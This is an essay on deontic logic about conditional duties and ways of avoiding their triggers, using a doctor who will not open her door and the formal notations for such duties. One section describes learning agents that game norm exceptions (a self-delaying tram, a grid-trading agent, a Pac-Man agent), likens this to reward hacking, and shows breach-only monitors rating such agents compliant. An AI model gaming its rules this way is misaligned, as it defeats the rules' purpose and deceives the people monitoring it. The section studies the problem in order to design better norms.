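# Avoiding the Triggers of Conditional Obligations in Deontic Logic

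## Conditional duties and the ways to avoid their triggers

A conditional obligation is a duty that binds only when some condition holds. For example, a borrower owes a fine if the book comes back late, and a doctor must treat a patient if the doctor knows that the patient is ill. Such duties belong to deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, which became a full branch of symbolic logic with Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951. Much of the literature on conditional duties is about what a person ought to do once the condition is true. But anyone who writes such duties, or judges whether somebody honoured them, also has to consider people and programs that make sure the condition never comes true.

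In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan describe a physician, Uma, whose neighbour Sam is ill. Uma has no obligation to treat him at first, because she does not know he is ill. Once Sam's daughter Ann tells her, Uma has a duty to treat him, or perhaps to call an ambulance or a specialist. Ann already had a duty to tell Uma, because she knew that her father was ill and that Uma did not know it. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan assume that nobody should be blamed for failing to do something they did not know needed doing, but they limit this premise. When Mary, a patient at St. Gibson's hospital, has a heart attack, the hospital "cannot plead ignorance", because it has an obligation to be aware of her condition at all times.

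In a variant of this case, Uma is at the window when Ann comes running up the path. Uma guesses why Ann has come and does not answer the door. Ann knocks for a while and goes home, and Sam gets no treatment.

Under the rule in the story, Uma did not breach any duty. She guessed that Sam was ill but never learned it, so her duty to treat him never began. A rule triggered by justified belief, rather than knowledge, might already apply to her. Most people will still feel that she did something wrong, but it is hard to say what in terms exact enough for a contract, a statute or a software specification.

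In a duty of the form "if A, then B is obligatory", A is the trigger (logicians say "antecedent") and B is the response. Uma's trigger is knowing that Sam is ill, and her response is getting him help. Trigger avoidance means acting so that the trigger stays false and the duty never takes effect. When the trigger is knowing a fact, as in Uma's case, this means acting so that the fact stays unknown to the person.

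### The vocabulary of obligation

Deontic logicians write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*", where *p* is any sentence that can be true or false. The symbol ¬ means "not", so O¬*p* means that *p* is forbidden, and ¬O¬*p* means that *p* is permitted.

To say when O*p* is true, they use possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. For any given world, some worlds are ideal, or at least acceptable, because everything obligatory in the given world gets done there. O*p* is true in the given world when *p* holds in all of these ideal worlds. Suppose that once Ann has told Uma, the evening can go three ways: Uma treats Sam, calls an ambulance, or goes back to bed. Only the first two worlds are ideal. "Sam gets help" holds in both, so it is obligatory. "Uma treats Sam herself" holds in only one, so it is permitted but not obligatory.

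Standard deontic logic is the benchmark system built on this picture, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls it the most cited and studied deontic system. In this logic, O is closed under logical consequence, so if *p* entails *q* and *p* is obligatory, *q* is obligatory too, because *q* holds in every world where *p* holds. If Uma must treat Sam tonight, she must treat somebody tonight. Duties also cannot contradict each other (¬(O*p* ∧ O¬*p*)), because the system assumes at least one ideal world, and Uma cannot both treat Sam and not treat him in the same world.

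Both principles can be disputed. Closure also implies that anyone who ought to mail a letter ought to mail it or burn it. This is Ross's paradox, which logicians typically attribute to how "or" works in ordinary language, according to Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*. The ban on contradictory duties rules out real moral dilemmas, which some philosophers think exist.

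Unlike necessity, obligation does not imply truth. An obligation is violated when O*p* is true and *p* is false. If Uma hears Ann out, closes the door and goes back to bed, then "Sam gets help" is obligatory but false, so the actual world is not among its own ideal worlds.

A violation therefore requires a duty in force, but in everyday talk "the rule" can mean either a general norm or a particular obligation that arises from it. The norm that doctors treat neighbours they know to be ill always holds, while Uma's obligation to get help for Sam exists only once she knows that Sam is ill. Pigozzi and van der Torre distinguish norms from the obligations that arise from them in a given context, and they consider it an obvious limitation of standard deontic logic that it represents only the obligations. This limitation is serious for analysing avoidance, because the norm still holds on the night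 when Uma ignores the door, but a list of the obligations in force that night includes none that she could breach.

Duties also come into force and lapse at different times. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes someone who promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday. The duty to keep the promise lasts as long as keeping it is possible. Once it is settled that the promise will not be kept, a duty to apologise takes its place.

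That duty to apologise is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one triggered by the violation of another duty. So are the duty to pay a fine for a late library book and the duty to put up a warning sign if there is a dog at a cottage where there should be none. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives an example from European law. AI systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk must meet a set of requirements, and if one fails them, Article 20 imposes a duty to take corrective action. Another duty in the Act only looks contrary-to-duty. If a notified body (an outside organisation that assesses such systems) stops meeting the conditions in Article 31, a duty to investigate follows. According to the same paper, the body has not broken an earlier duty, so the duty to investigate is an ordinary conditional one.

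A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when something happens that ought not to, so a person who keeps that from happening is behaving well. For example, a reader who returns every library book on time never owes a fine, and nobody would call that evasion. Preventing a duty from taking effect therefore can't be wrong in itself.

Detachment is the step from a conditional duty to an unconditional one, and it takes two forms. Factual detachment infers that B is obligatory from "if A, B is obligatory" and the premise that A is true. Deontic detachment draws the same conclusion from the same conditional and the premise that A is obligatory. The two forms can produce conflicting duties, as in Roderick Chisholm's 1963 example. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. He ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he does not go. In fact, he stays at home. Unrestricted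 use of both forms then gives him a duty to tell them and a duty not to. Uma, at her window, prevents factual detachment by keeping its second premise, A, from becoming true.

### Ways to keep a duty from taking effect

The simplest way to avoid a conditional duty is to prevent its trigger. Uma could persuade Sam to have a flu vaccination in October, so that he doesn't get flu in January and she has no duty to him as a doctor. She could also move to another town in December because she has heard him coughing. Both acts keep the trigger false, and the logic does not distinguish between them.

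Uma can also avoid learning that the fact has occurred, as she does when she leaves the door shut. Whether this spares her the duty depends on how the rule is worded. If the trigger is "Uma knows that Sam is ill", she has no duty as long as she doesn't know. If the trigger is simply "Sam is ill", she has the duty whether she knows or not, and her ignorance can at best excuse a breach. An excuse protects her less than having no duty, since other people can examine and reject it.

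The remaining way to avoid a duty is to bring about an exception that cancels it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on training software agents to follow norms, calls this "norm avoidance" and gives several examples. People who must stay indoors unless they have a dog to walk can adopt a dog. An automated tram that may not exceed the speed limit unless it is behind schedule can wait at the stop to take on more passengers, then speed to make up the time. If it had left on time, it would have arrived on time without speeding, but with fewer passengers. An agent on a smart electricity grid may not buy from the national network unless it has consumed less than the optimum from a shared local pool. It therefore consumes slightly less than the optimum, buys energy, stores it, and profits when prices rise.

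The thesis also discusses a vegan version of Pac-Man that Neufeld and colleagues devised. The rules forbid eating ghosts, except that Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost when next to one, to protect himself. Eating ghosts still earns points, so an agent seeking points has an incentive to move next to an orange ghost, even though the exception was meant for emergencies.

An exception can be formally rewritten as part of the trigger. "No speeding unless late" is equivalent to "if the tram is not late, it must not speed", so a tram that makes itself late makes that trigger false. The practical difference is timing. Uma prevents a duty from ever starting, while the tram is already subject to the speed limit when it begins to delay itself, so it ends a duty it already had. Anyone checking for avoidance therefore has to look at how duties ended as well as whether they began.

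### Open violation and escape from the sanction

Avoidance is easy to confuse with two other kinds of conduct, and in both of those there is a breach.

Openly violating a duty differs from avoiding its trigger, because the duty is already in force when the agent breaks it. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines disobedience as intentional violation of a norm and sorts it into four types. A driverless taxi that speeds on an empty road to save time commits direct disobedience. One that speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency has a justification and expects the fine to be waived. Activists who post banned images to get the ban changed are practising civil disobedience. An owner whose car always speeds, to show off that fines do not matter to the rich, is a troll.

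The taxi in the medical emergency and the tram both speed under an exception. Slavkovik and colleagues treat the taxi's speeding as a breach whose sanction the institution waives, so the breach stays on record with the reason given for it. The tram's exception is part of the norm itself, so there is no breach to record and nobody asks for a reason. Whoever drafts the rule chooses between the two approaches, and an exception handled as a waiver is much harder to exploit unnoticed.

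The other kind of conduct is to break the duty and escape only the penalty. In *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics*, Boella and van der Torre (2005) modelled an agent that reasons about the authority enforcing its obligations and can violate a norm in the belief that no sanction will follow. Two years later, in *An Attacker Model for Normative Multi-agent Systems*, they added agents that use their power over the world to avoid sanctions. For example, an offender can get elected to parliament, since members are immune from punishment in some countries. Others bribe officials or change their network address so that an access-control system can no longer block them.

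Their definition of an obligation shows where these tricks bite. It has a condition Y, a required act *x*, a violation and a sanction *s*, linked by rules that run roughly as follows:

- if Y, the authority has the goal that the agent does *x*;
- if Y and the agent does not do *x*, the authority has the goal of recognising a violation;
- if Y and the authority has recognised a violation, it has the goal of imposing *s*.

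The briber and the member of parliament affect only the last two lines. The first line still applies to them, so they owed *x* and did not do it. But every line has Y as a condition, so an agent that keeps Y false needs no immunity or bribe, because no line ever applies to it. Uma avoided the duty itself by not opening the door. If she had listened to Ann, gone back to bed and later talked a disciplinary board out of acting, she would have avoided only a sanction.

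### Why a clean record attracts avoidance

An institution that looks for violations will usually find nothing against an avoider. In the monitoring procedure that Slavkovik and colleagues propose, one function computes which duties detach in the circumstances, and a second identifies those the agent has breached. If the agent has breached none, the procedure closes the case with the status "compliant" and the type "Obedient". Uma behind her door would get the same label as a doctor who sat up all night with Sam, because questions about intention and justification come up only after a breach.

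Alcaraz puts the bookkeeping into a formula. For each step that an agent takes, C is −1 if its conduct fails to comply with the norm and 0 otherwise, while D is −1 if an exception has defeated the norm and 0 otherwise. The violation score is

V = min(0, C − D).

If the tram speeds while on time, C = −1 and D = 0, so V = −1, which is a violation. If it speeds while late, C = −1 and D = −1, so V = 0, the same score as for keeping to the limit. The late tram has not complied with the speed limit, but this is not a violation, so counting violations misses the failure to comply.

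Now suppose the tram is strictly law-abiding. It minimises violations first and considers how many passengers it carries only when options tie. Leaving on time and keeping to the limit violates no duty, while leaving on time and speeding violates one and is ruled out. Waiting and then speeding also violates no duty, and it fills the tram, so the tram chooses it. Doubling the fine for speeding would not change this choice, because the chosen plan never incurs the fine. If anything, a heavier fine makes matters worse, because it gives an agent that might have risked an open violation a reason to look for an exception instead.

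Alcaraz compares this with reward hacking, in which a learning agent gets its reward in a way its designer didn't intend. The comparison is fair, though avoidance is older than learning agents, and Alcaraz doubts that it can be eliminated among people. They can lie about why they did something. Someone who adopts a dog for the sake of the walks also behaves just like a real dog lover, and neither violates any rule, so a law against such adoptions would probably keep dog lovers from adopting too.

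## Deciding whether avoiding a trigger is required, allowed or wrong

Anyone who wants to forbid avoidance must first decide which avoidance is bad, because a law against adopting a dog for the sake of the walks would also apply to dog lovers. A formula doesn't show which avoidance is bad, since vaccinating Sam and ignoring Ann's knock have the same logical form. They differ in what the duty is for and whom it protects, and a drafter has to settle that before choosing a notation.

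Avoiding a trigger is required when the trigger is itself a wrong. It is allowed when the trigger is an undertaking the agent is free to accept or decline. It is wrong when somebody has a claim on the agent whether or not the trigger occurs, and avoiding the trigger only blocks that claim. Somebody has a claim on the agent if the agent would wrong them by refusing. A drafter can represent these three cases by ranking outcomes differently in each, but the ranking only records a moral judgement that somebody has already made.

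### Triggers that are wrongs

The stock example of a contrary-to-duty obligation comes from James Forrester in 1984. Nobody ought to murder, but anyone who is going to murder ought to do it gently. Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, describe such obligations as guidance for wrongdoers. A separate duty already forbids the trigger, so a person who avoids it is simply obeying that duty.

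A drafter can still make a mistake by choosing a trigger that is only a proxy for the wrongdoing. Suppose a reader owes a fine "if the library's records show the book as late". The reader can keep this trigger false by returning the book on time, but also by keeping the book and altering the records. Whether a trigger can be avoided also depends on timing. One example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "if he is guilty, he should confess". Before the crime, he ought to keep the trigger false. Afterwards the trigger is settled, meaning that it is true whatever he does now, and he can only avoid being discovered.

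### Triggers that are optional

Nobody has to make a promise, but anyone who makes one has to keep it. Chappell (2021), in *Puzzling Conditional Obligations*, proposes that a duty is truly conditional if violating it is bad and complying with it is morally neutral compared with cancelling it. Breaking a promise is bad, for example, but keeping one is no better than never having made it, so Chappell sees no moral reason to make extra promises just to keep them. If complying were good in itself, people would have a reason to make the trigger true so that they could comply.

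Suppose a rule requires an employer who hires a fiftieth employee to set up a works council, an elected body that represents the staff to the management. An employer with 49 employees may stop hiring and say openly that the works council is the reason. The 49 have no complaint under the rule, because the legislature decided that firms of their size could do without a council. Similarly, in Muñoz and Pummer's example, a driver must wear a seatbelt, but a person who hates seatbelts may take the train instead.

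Some of the employer's other ways to stay below fifty are less innocent. A firm with sixty employees could split into two companies of thirty, with the same managers in the same building. Sixty people would still work for one management with no council to represent them, which is what the rule was meant to deal with. A drafter therefore has to classify the ways of avoiding a trigger as well as the trigger itself.

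Chappell also uses the test to pick out duties that only look conditional. One example is the duty to give a lot to charity, which many people believe the rich have. Giving does good, so there is as much reason to become rich and give as to give once rich. Chappell imagines a young person who could be an artist, earning $40,000 a year and donating 10% of it, or a trader, earning $500,000 and donating 1%. The trader would give $5,000 and the artist $4,000, yet people are more likely to call the trader selfish. A commenter on the post raised a fair objection to this example, that the reaction is to the fraction donated and has little to do with actual versus potential income.

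A person can also have a moral reason to do something without having a duty to do it. Even if there is some moral reason to become a trader, the artist may still be free to paint. So when a duty fails Chappell's test, there is some reason against avoiding its trigger, but avoiding it is wrong only if somebody also has a claim.

### Claims that exist anyway

Uma's case belongs here because leaving the door shut doesn't make Sam healthier or Uma less able to help him, but only keeps her from learning about his condition.

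Someone who takes Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan's premise about ignorance strictly will object that Sam has a need but no claim on Uma until she knows about it. Even then, Sam and Ann can complain that Uma kept them from telling her. On this view, that is what she did wrong, whereas if Sam already had a claim, her wrong was failing to treat Sam. Uma acted wrongly on both views, but a drafter has to choose between them because they lead to different rules and perhaps different penalties.

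### Preventing the need or blocking the claim

Chappell's test helps with harder cases if one applies it to each part of a trigger separately. "Uma knows that Sam is ill" requires that Sam is ill and that Uma finds out. Nobody has a reason to make Sam ill so that Uma can treat him, but once he is ill, there is good reason to make sure she finds out, which is why Ann had a duty to tell her. The October vaccination prevents the illness, so Sam doesn't need a doctor in January. The shut door only keeps Uma from finding out, so Sam still needs a doctor and doesn't get one.

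A practical check is to compare how the person protected by the duty fares when the trigger is avoided with how they would fare if it occurred and got a proper response. Sam is at least as well off vaccinated as ill and then treated, but is worse off when the daughter goes home alone than after a proper response. Promises need a little more care, because a friend who was never promised a lift also goes without one. However, the duty to keep promises protects people who rely on them, and this friend has had the chance to make other plans.

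Suppose Uma, a doctor, moves away in December because she has heard Sam coughing. Moving does nothing for his health, so she hasn't prevented his need for treatment. But he isn't seriously ill yet, people may generally live where they like, and other doctors can treat him. Her motive is unattractive, but Sam is in the same position as if she had moved for a better job. Her move therefore seems allowed.

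It would be different if Uma had already taken Sam on as a patient and left without handing him over to a colleague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes general obligations, which people have as moral agents, from those that come with a role, such as a lifeguard's obligation to save swimmers, which comes from the lifeguard's abilities and contract. A lifeguard who resigns in March does nothing wrong by avoiding a summer of rescues, since the employer can hire somebody else, but one who resigns on seeing a swimmer go under has blocked a claim. Uma would be in much the same position as the second lifeguard if Sam were already badly ill and she were the only doctor within reach.

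Another borderline case is the passer-by who crosses the street to avoid a beggar. Whether this is wrong depends on what the passer-by would owe if the two met. If giving to this particular person is optional, the passer-by has avoided no duty. If there is a general duty to give something to the poor over the year, crossing the street doesn't avoid it, because that duty doesn't depend on meeting this beggar. But if the person seems to have collapsed, anyone nearby would have a duty at least to phone for help, and a passer-by who crosses the street to avoid finding out is doing what Uma did.

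### Marcus on avoiding conflicts of duty

People also avoid triggers for a more respectable reason, to keep from taking on more obligations than they can meet. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that this is a duty in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). Her example, as Greenspan (1983) summarises it, is a doctor with two patients who need attention equally. The doctor ought to save each but cannot save both. Marcus held that the doctor faces a real dilemma and is not merely unsure which patient to save.

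Such a case seems to make the moral code inconsistent, but Marcus denied this. On the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The doctor's rules pass, because there are worlds in which two patients never need the same doctor at once. Marcus then added a second-order principle, that is, a duty about duties. People ought to conduct their lives and arrange their institutions so that whenever they ought to do A and ought to do B, they can do both. If C stands for "can", they should keep the following false:

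OA ∧ OB ∧ ¬C(A ∧ B).

One way to prevent a conflict between duties is to stop one of them from arising, as when someone who has promised Friday to one friend declines to promise it to another. This is trigger avoidance, and here it is a duty, even though promising is not wrong in itself. Another way is to make it possible to fulfil both duties, as a hospital does by putting a second doctor on call.

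Taken literally, the principle would justify too much avoidance. People could avoid most conflicts by having no patients, friends or children. If Uma already had a patient to look after that night, she could cite the principle to justify leaving the door shut. A defence attorney must keep a client's disclosures confidential but must also tell the court when the client commits perjury. An attorney can avoid that conflict by taking care never to learn the truth, but the court still hears the perjury. The formula stays false in all these cases, so the principle needs a restriction. People may avoid conflicts by declining optional undertakings or by adding capacity, but not by blocking a claim that already exists. The attorney could instead try to persuade the client not to lie.

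Many philosophers reject the assumption behind the principle. They argue that if the doctor had both duties, the doctor would have a duty to save both patients, which is impossible, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. On this view the doctor's real duty is to save one or the other, so a doctor who saves one patient has done nothing wrong, and there was no conflict of duties to avoid. The other patient still dies, which is reason enough for the hospital to have a second doctor but no reason for the doctor to stay at home. Marcus's advice is thus more convincing as a call for more capacity than as a defence of having fewer duties.

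Planning also cannot prevent every conflict. A person who makes two incompatible promises has caused the conflict, but some conflicts are forced on people, as when a concentration camp guard in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* makes a mother choose which of her children will live. The philosopher Thomas Hill argues that morality must guide people in whatever situation they are in, even if they are there through their own fault. Anyone writing a set of duties therefore has to say what happens when the duties conflict, however firmly the agent is told to avoid conflicts.

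### Horton's all-or-nothing problem

An argument from Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) seems to make avoidance a duty in a much less welcome case. Two children are in mortal danger. A bystander can do nothing, save one child at the cost of both arms, or save both children at the same cost. Horton finds two claims plausible:

1. The bystander may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great.
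2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving the other as well costs nothing more.

Together they amount to a conditional duty to save both children if you save either. The trigger is saving at least one child, and the bystander may avoid it according to the first claim. Suppose the bystander dislikes one of the children and will not save both. Doing nothing is permissible and saving only one is wrong, so it seems to follow that the bystander ought to save neither. Hardly anyone wants to tell a person who is willing to save one child to let that child die in order to avoid a duty to save both.

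Horton's solution is to give up the first claim for people who are willing to make the sacrifice. A bystander who is willing to save one child ought to save both or, failing that, save one. Only an unwilling bystander may do nothing. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties. Nobody who makes such a sacrifice would have gone beyond the call of duty, because their willingness would have made it a duty. And if two people both keep their arms, the one who was willing to give them up would have done wrong, while the one who never considered it would not. Willingness also becomes a trigger itself, so people might avoid the duty by making themselves unwilling. Pummer sets aside the case of someone who becomes unwilling merely to avoid saving only one, treating it as a separate problem.

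Pummer instead rejects the step from the two claims to the conclusion, which relies on the principle that if A and C are permissible and B is wrong, then someone who is not going to do C ought to do A. The principle works for "if you are not going to say something nice, say nothing", but it fails badly elsewhere. Suppose each of two buttons drops whoever presses it into red-hot coals. The first saves a hundred children, and the second saves the same hundred and also keeps another child from losing a foot. By the principle, someone who will not press the second button ought to let all hundred die. Pummer concludes that a bystander who is not going to save both children instead has a conditional permission to save one or save none. This also counts against treating the conditional as a duty to make a whole "if" sentence true. On that reading, "if you do not save both, save neither" would mean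 only "save both or neither", which Pummer accepts.

In their joint paper, Muñoz and Pummer found that Pummer's earlier rule needed revising. The rule permitted whatever was permissible anyway, plus the best of the remaining options. They tested it on a case from Frances Kamm, in which someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch and can keep the promise, stay at home, or skip lunch to save a stranger's life at great personal sacrifice. If the rescue would mean losing their legs, the rule implies that anyone who skips the lunch must give up their legs to save the stranger, which is far out of proportion.

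Their new rule uses two kinds of reason. Requiring reasons tend to make an act obligatory, while justifying reasons only tend to make it permissible. Once the agent has ruled out one option, any other is permissible if the justifying reason for it outweighs the requiring reason for each remaining rival. If the agent has ruled out saving both children, saving one is the best option left and so is permissible. Saving none is worse, but avoiding the loss of both arms justifies it. The rule also permits staying at home instead of saving the stranger, for the same reason.

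Muñoz and Pummer mention Seth Lazar and Christian Barry, and also Chris Tucker, as defending the conclusion that Horton wanted to avoid, that saving none is better than saving only one. On this view a wrong act never ranks above a permissible one, but a child dies whom somebody was willing to save. Jin (2021), in *A Holist Deontological Solution to the All or Nothing Problem*, instead denies that saving only one is wrong. The conditional permission looks like the better answer, since it leaves the second child with a complaint but doesn't make that complaint a reason to let the first one die. If that is right, the bystander may avoid the trigger but never has a duty to.

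The permission depends on the size of the sacrifice. Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains that keeping both arms is the only interest at stake that the bystander's prerogative protects, so a bystander who gives them up has to save both children. Pummer adds that if the rescue required no sacrifice, the bystander ought to save both children or, failing that, one. The children need help in either case, and only the size of the sacrifice excuses a refusal. Uma can't use this excuse, because answering the door and calling an ambulance would have taken her only a few minutes.

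People who draft laws face the same problem whenever the trigger is a good deed. Suppose a law requires anyone who stops at a road accident to stay until the ambulance arrives, and fines those who leave early but not those who drive past. A driver who can spare only ten minutes then has a reason not to stop. The law could remove that reason by waiving the fine when the driver's help left the victim better off, while still treating leaving early as a breach.

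### Questions for placing a duty

These questions, taken in order, place a particular way of avoiding a particular duty:

1. Is the trigger itself a wrong? If so, avoidance is required, provided that the agent prevents the wrong and doesn't just hide it.
2. Is the trigger an optional undertaking that would leave the agent with more duties than it can fulfil? If so, the agent ought to decline it or find the capacity to do both.
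3. With the trigger avoided, is anyone still in the situation that the response was meant to remedy? If not, avoidance is allowed.
4. Does that person have a claim on this agent, through the agent's role, an earlier undertaking, or being the one at hand who can help? If not, avoidance is allowed.
5. Would letting the trigger come true and then responding have cost so much that the agent could fairly refuse? If so, avoidance is allowed. If not, it is wrong.

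## Writing the conditional duty

Once a drafter has decided whether avoiding a trigger is required, allowed or wrong, the duty needs a form that keeps to that decision. Deontic logicians mostly write "if A, then B is obligatory" in one of three ways:

- wide scope, O(A→B), a duty to make the whole conditional true;
- narrow scope, A→OB, a duty to do B that exists only if A holds;
- dyadic obligation, O(B|A), a two-place operator that reads "given A, B is obligatory".

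Under all of these formalizations, an agent who lets A come true and then fails to do B has done wrong. They differ about worlds where A is false, which are the worlds an avoider chooses. We can compare them by asking what each implies about Uma on the night she leaves the door shut. Here A is "Uma knows that Sam is ill" and B is "Uma gets him help".

### Wide and narrow scope

The arrow in the first two forms is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is false only when A is true and B is false. O(A→B) therefore means that Uma must not both know about Sam's illness and leave him without help. She can satisfy this by getting him help or by not knowing. Behind her door she satisfies it completely, but only vacuously, meaning that she meets the requirement only because its trigger never occurs.

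On the narrow-scope reading, A→OB, Uma has no duty that night, so there is nothing to fulfil. But A→OB is true whenever A is false, whatever B is, so "If Uma knows that Sam is ill, she must burn his house down" is as true that night as the real rule. The negation of A→OB is A ∧ ¬OB, so anyone who denies the arson rule also asserts that Uma knows Sam is ill. So while A is false, the truth of A→OB doesn't show which norms exist.

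A stronger conditional would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* notes that people who favour narrow scope typically use a non-classical conditional, which depends on what holds in the nearest worlds where its antecedent is true. On this reading, if Uma had learned that Sam was ill, she would have had to get him help but not to burn anything. This restores the norm, but Uma still has no duty that night, so she doesn't breach one.

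Wide and narrow scope also produce the same breaches, since under both Uma does wrong exactly when she knows and does not help. Fink's *The Property of Rationality* examines a similar thesis held by John Broome, the best-known defender of wide scope, that whether somebody is fully rational does not depend on whether the conditional requirements of rationality have wide or narrow scope. A monitor that checks only for breaches will therefore give the same results with either form. The difference is that if Uma does not know, she has met a demand under wide scope but was never subject to one under narrow scope.

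### Dropping the condition or meeting the demand

It seems wrong to credit Uma with meeting a demand. Philosophers of rationality have argued about this at length, with attitudes in place of A and B. Their usual example is the requirement to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. With narrow scope, anyone who has the belief must form the intention. But as Way points out in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, the belief may come from wishful thinking, and then rationality hardly requires the person to act on it. Wide scope forbids only having the belief while lacking the intention, so the person can also satisfy the requirement by giving up the belief.

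Mark Schroeder objects that the wide-scope view treats two ways of satisfying the requirement as equally good. People can follow their conscience and do what they believe they ought to do, or they can rationalise by dropping that belief because they are not going to act on it anyway.

Niko Kolodny has also pressed this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, which he wrote with John Brunero, applies it to people who intend an end but not the means they believe necessary. They can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by intending the means, giving up the end, or dropping the belief that the means are necessary. But giving up the end may seem "more like escaping from the requirement than coming to comply with it", which is very close to the complaint about Uma.

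Way accepts that the wide-scope requirement is symmetric and attributes the asymmetry to a further principle of rationality, that people must form and drop their attitudes for suitable reasons. "I am not going to do it" is not a suitable reason for ceasing to believe that one should. Broome independently worked out a similar defence. Schroeder had considered a reply of this sort and thought that it brought narrow scope back, because if you may not drop the belief, you can satisfy the requirement only by forming the intention. Way answers that the principle forbids dropping the belief only on that ground, so somebody who finds evidence that the belief was mistaken may still drop it.

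Part of the disagreement is that Broome takes requirements to govern states, such as believing one ought to do something without intending to do it, while Kolodny takes them to govern processes, such as moving from that belief to the intention. A rule about states cannot distinguish a person who follows conscience from one who rationalises the belief away, because both end up in a permitted state.

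Way's defence seems right about rationality, but it is hard for a drafter to use against avoidance. Uma's rule would become O(A→B) plus a ban on staying ignorant to escape having to help. Somebody would then have to find out why she left the door shut, which is as hard as finding out why somebody adopted a dog. The drafter could instead ban leaving the door shut for any reason, but that ban would also apply to a doctor who left it shut because she was in the bath. By itself, wide scope suits only duties for which avoiding the trigger is as good as responding to it.

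### Chisholm's four sentences

Wide and narrow scope have another problem, which has nothing to do with motives. It shows up in Chisholm's example of Jones and his neighbours. With *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming", the usual translation into standard deontic logic is:

1. Jones ought to go: O*g*.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(*g*→*t*).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them: ¬*g*→O¬*t*.
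4. He does not go: ¬*g*.

The English sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others, but their translation is inconsistent. By the first two formulas, *g* and *g*→*t* hold in every ideal world, so *t* does too, which gives O*t*. The last two give O¬*t* by modus ponens. Standard deontic logic rules out both holding together.

The translation also gives one conditional wide scope and the other narrow scope, although they look alike in English. Gabbay and Straßer, in *Reactive Standard Deontic Logic*, list uniform treatment among the conditions for a good translation, and they go through the alternatives that Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn examined. None of the four combinations works:

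| "If he goes, he tells them" | "If he does not go, he does not tell them" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| wide | narrow | contradiction |
| narrow | narrow | *g*→O*t* follows from ¬*g* |
| wide | wide | O(¬*g*→¬*t*) follows from O*g* |
| narrow | wide | both conditionals are redundant |

The redundancy comes from the same features of the two forms that cause the problem in Uma's case. The narrow-scope duty to tell is true merely because Jones stays at home, just as the arson rule is true because Uma doesn't know. The wide-scope duty not to tell is true merely because Jones ought not to stay at home. By the same reasoning, the ban on murder implies both that it ought to be that if Smith murders, he does it gently, and that it ought to be that if he murders, he does it cruelly.

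Giving both conditionals narrow scope has another drawback, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a broken promise. You ought to keep the promise, and you ought to apologise because you will not keep it. In this logic, the two duties combine into a duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. Allowing contradictory duties doesn't help, because in systems of this kind one contradiction between duties makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Gabbay and Straßer say researchers now call the system "silly deontic logic".

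Jones also avoids a trigger. By staying at home he keeps *g* false, so he never has to tell anyone he is coming, but staying at home is wrong because he ought to go. Staying at home is also the trigger of the other conditional, and he ought to avoid that one. A usable notation should write both conditionals in the same way and use a separate sentence, "Jones ought to go", to specify which trigger he should avoid.

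### Dyadic obligation

Dyadic obligation can express a duty that holds given some condition. Lewis's 1974 paper on the subject, reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (2000), begins with the example of a robbery. Nobody ought to rob you, so it also ought not to happen that somebody robs you and someone then helps you. But given that somebody has robbed you, someone ought to help you. The robbery rules out the best worlds, and in the best of the remaining worlds you get help.

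This requires a ranking of worlds from better to worse, since a division into ideal and non-ideal worlds would put every world with a robbery in the same class. Bengt Hansson gave the basic rule in 1969:

O(B|A) is true when B holds in all the best A-worlds.

An unconditional duty OB is the special case with no restriction on A, so it is true when B holds in all the best worlds there are.

Chisholm's sentences can now all be true together when the world where Jones goes and tells ranks first, the world where he stays at home and says nothing ranks second, and the other two rank lower. O*g* is true because he goes in the best world, O(*t*|*g*) because he tells in the best world where he goes, and O(¬*t*|¬*g*) because he says nothing in the best world where he stays at home. ¬*g* can be true as well. Neither conditional is redundant, because staying at home doesn't change the ranking, and ranking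 a world where he goes first doesn't settle the order of the worlds where he stays at home.

The norm about Uma also still holds if she avoids learning that Sam is ill. Whether or not she actually knows, in the best of the worlds where she knows, she gets him help and burns nothing down.

Under Lewis's own rule, which differs slightly from Hansson's, O(B|A) is true when some world with both A and B is better than every world with A and without B. The two rules agree as long as worlds do not get better and better without end. But suppose that Uma's response is better the sooner it comes, and that there is no soonest possible moment. Then there are no best A-worlds for Hansson's rule to apply to. Under Lewis's rule, she must respond within an hour, within a minute, within a second and so on, and no response satisfies all of these duties. A drafter can avoid the problem by setting a deadline.

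When a trigger A is impossible, a convention must settle what is obligatory given A. Hansson's convention makes everything obligatory, while the one Lewis prefers makes nothing obligatory. Lewis thought either would do, but the case can come up in software that deletes worlds from its model as they cease to be possible. By morning, no world is left in which Uma learns about Sam in time, so the program will report either that every response was obligatory or that none was. Neither report is useful. The program should use the worlds that were still possible when Ann knocked.

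### One duty, three rankings

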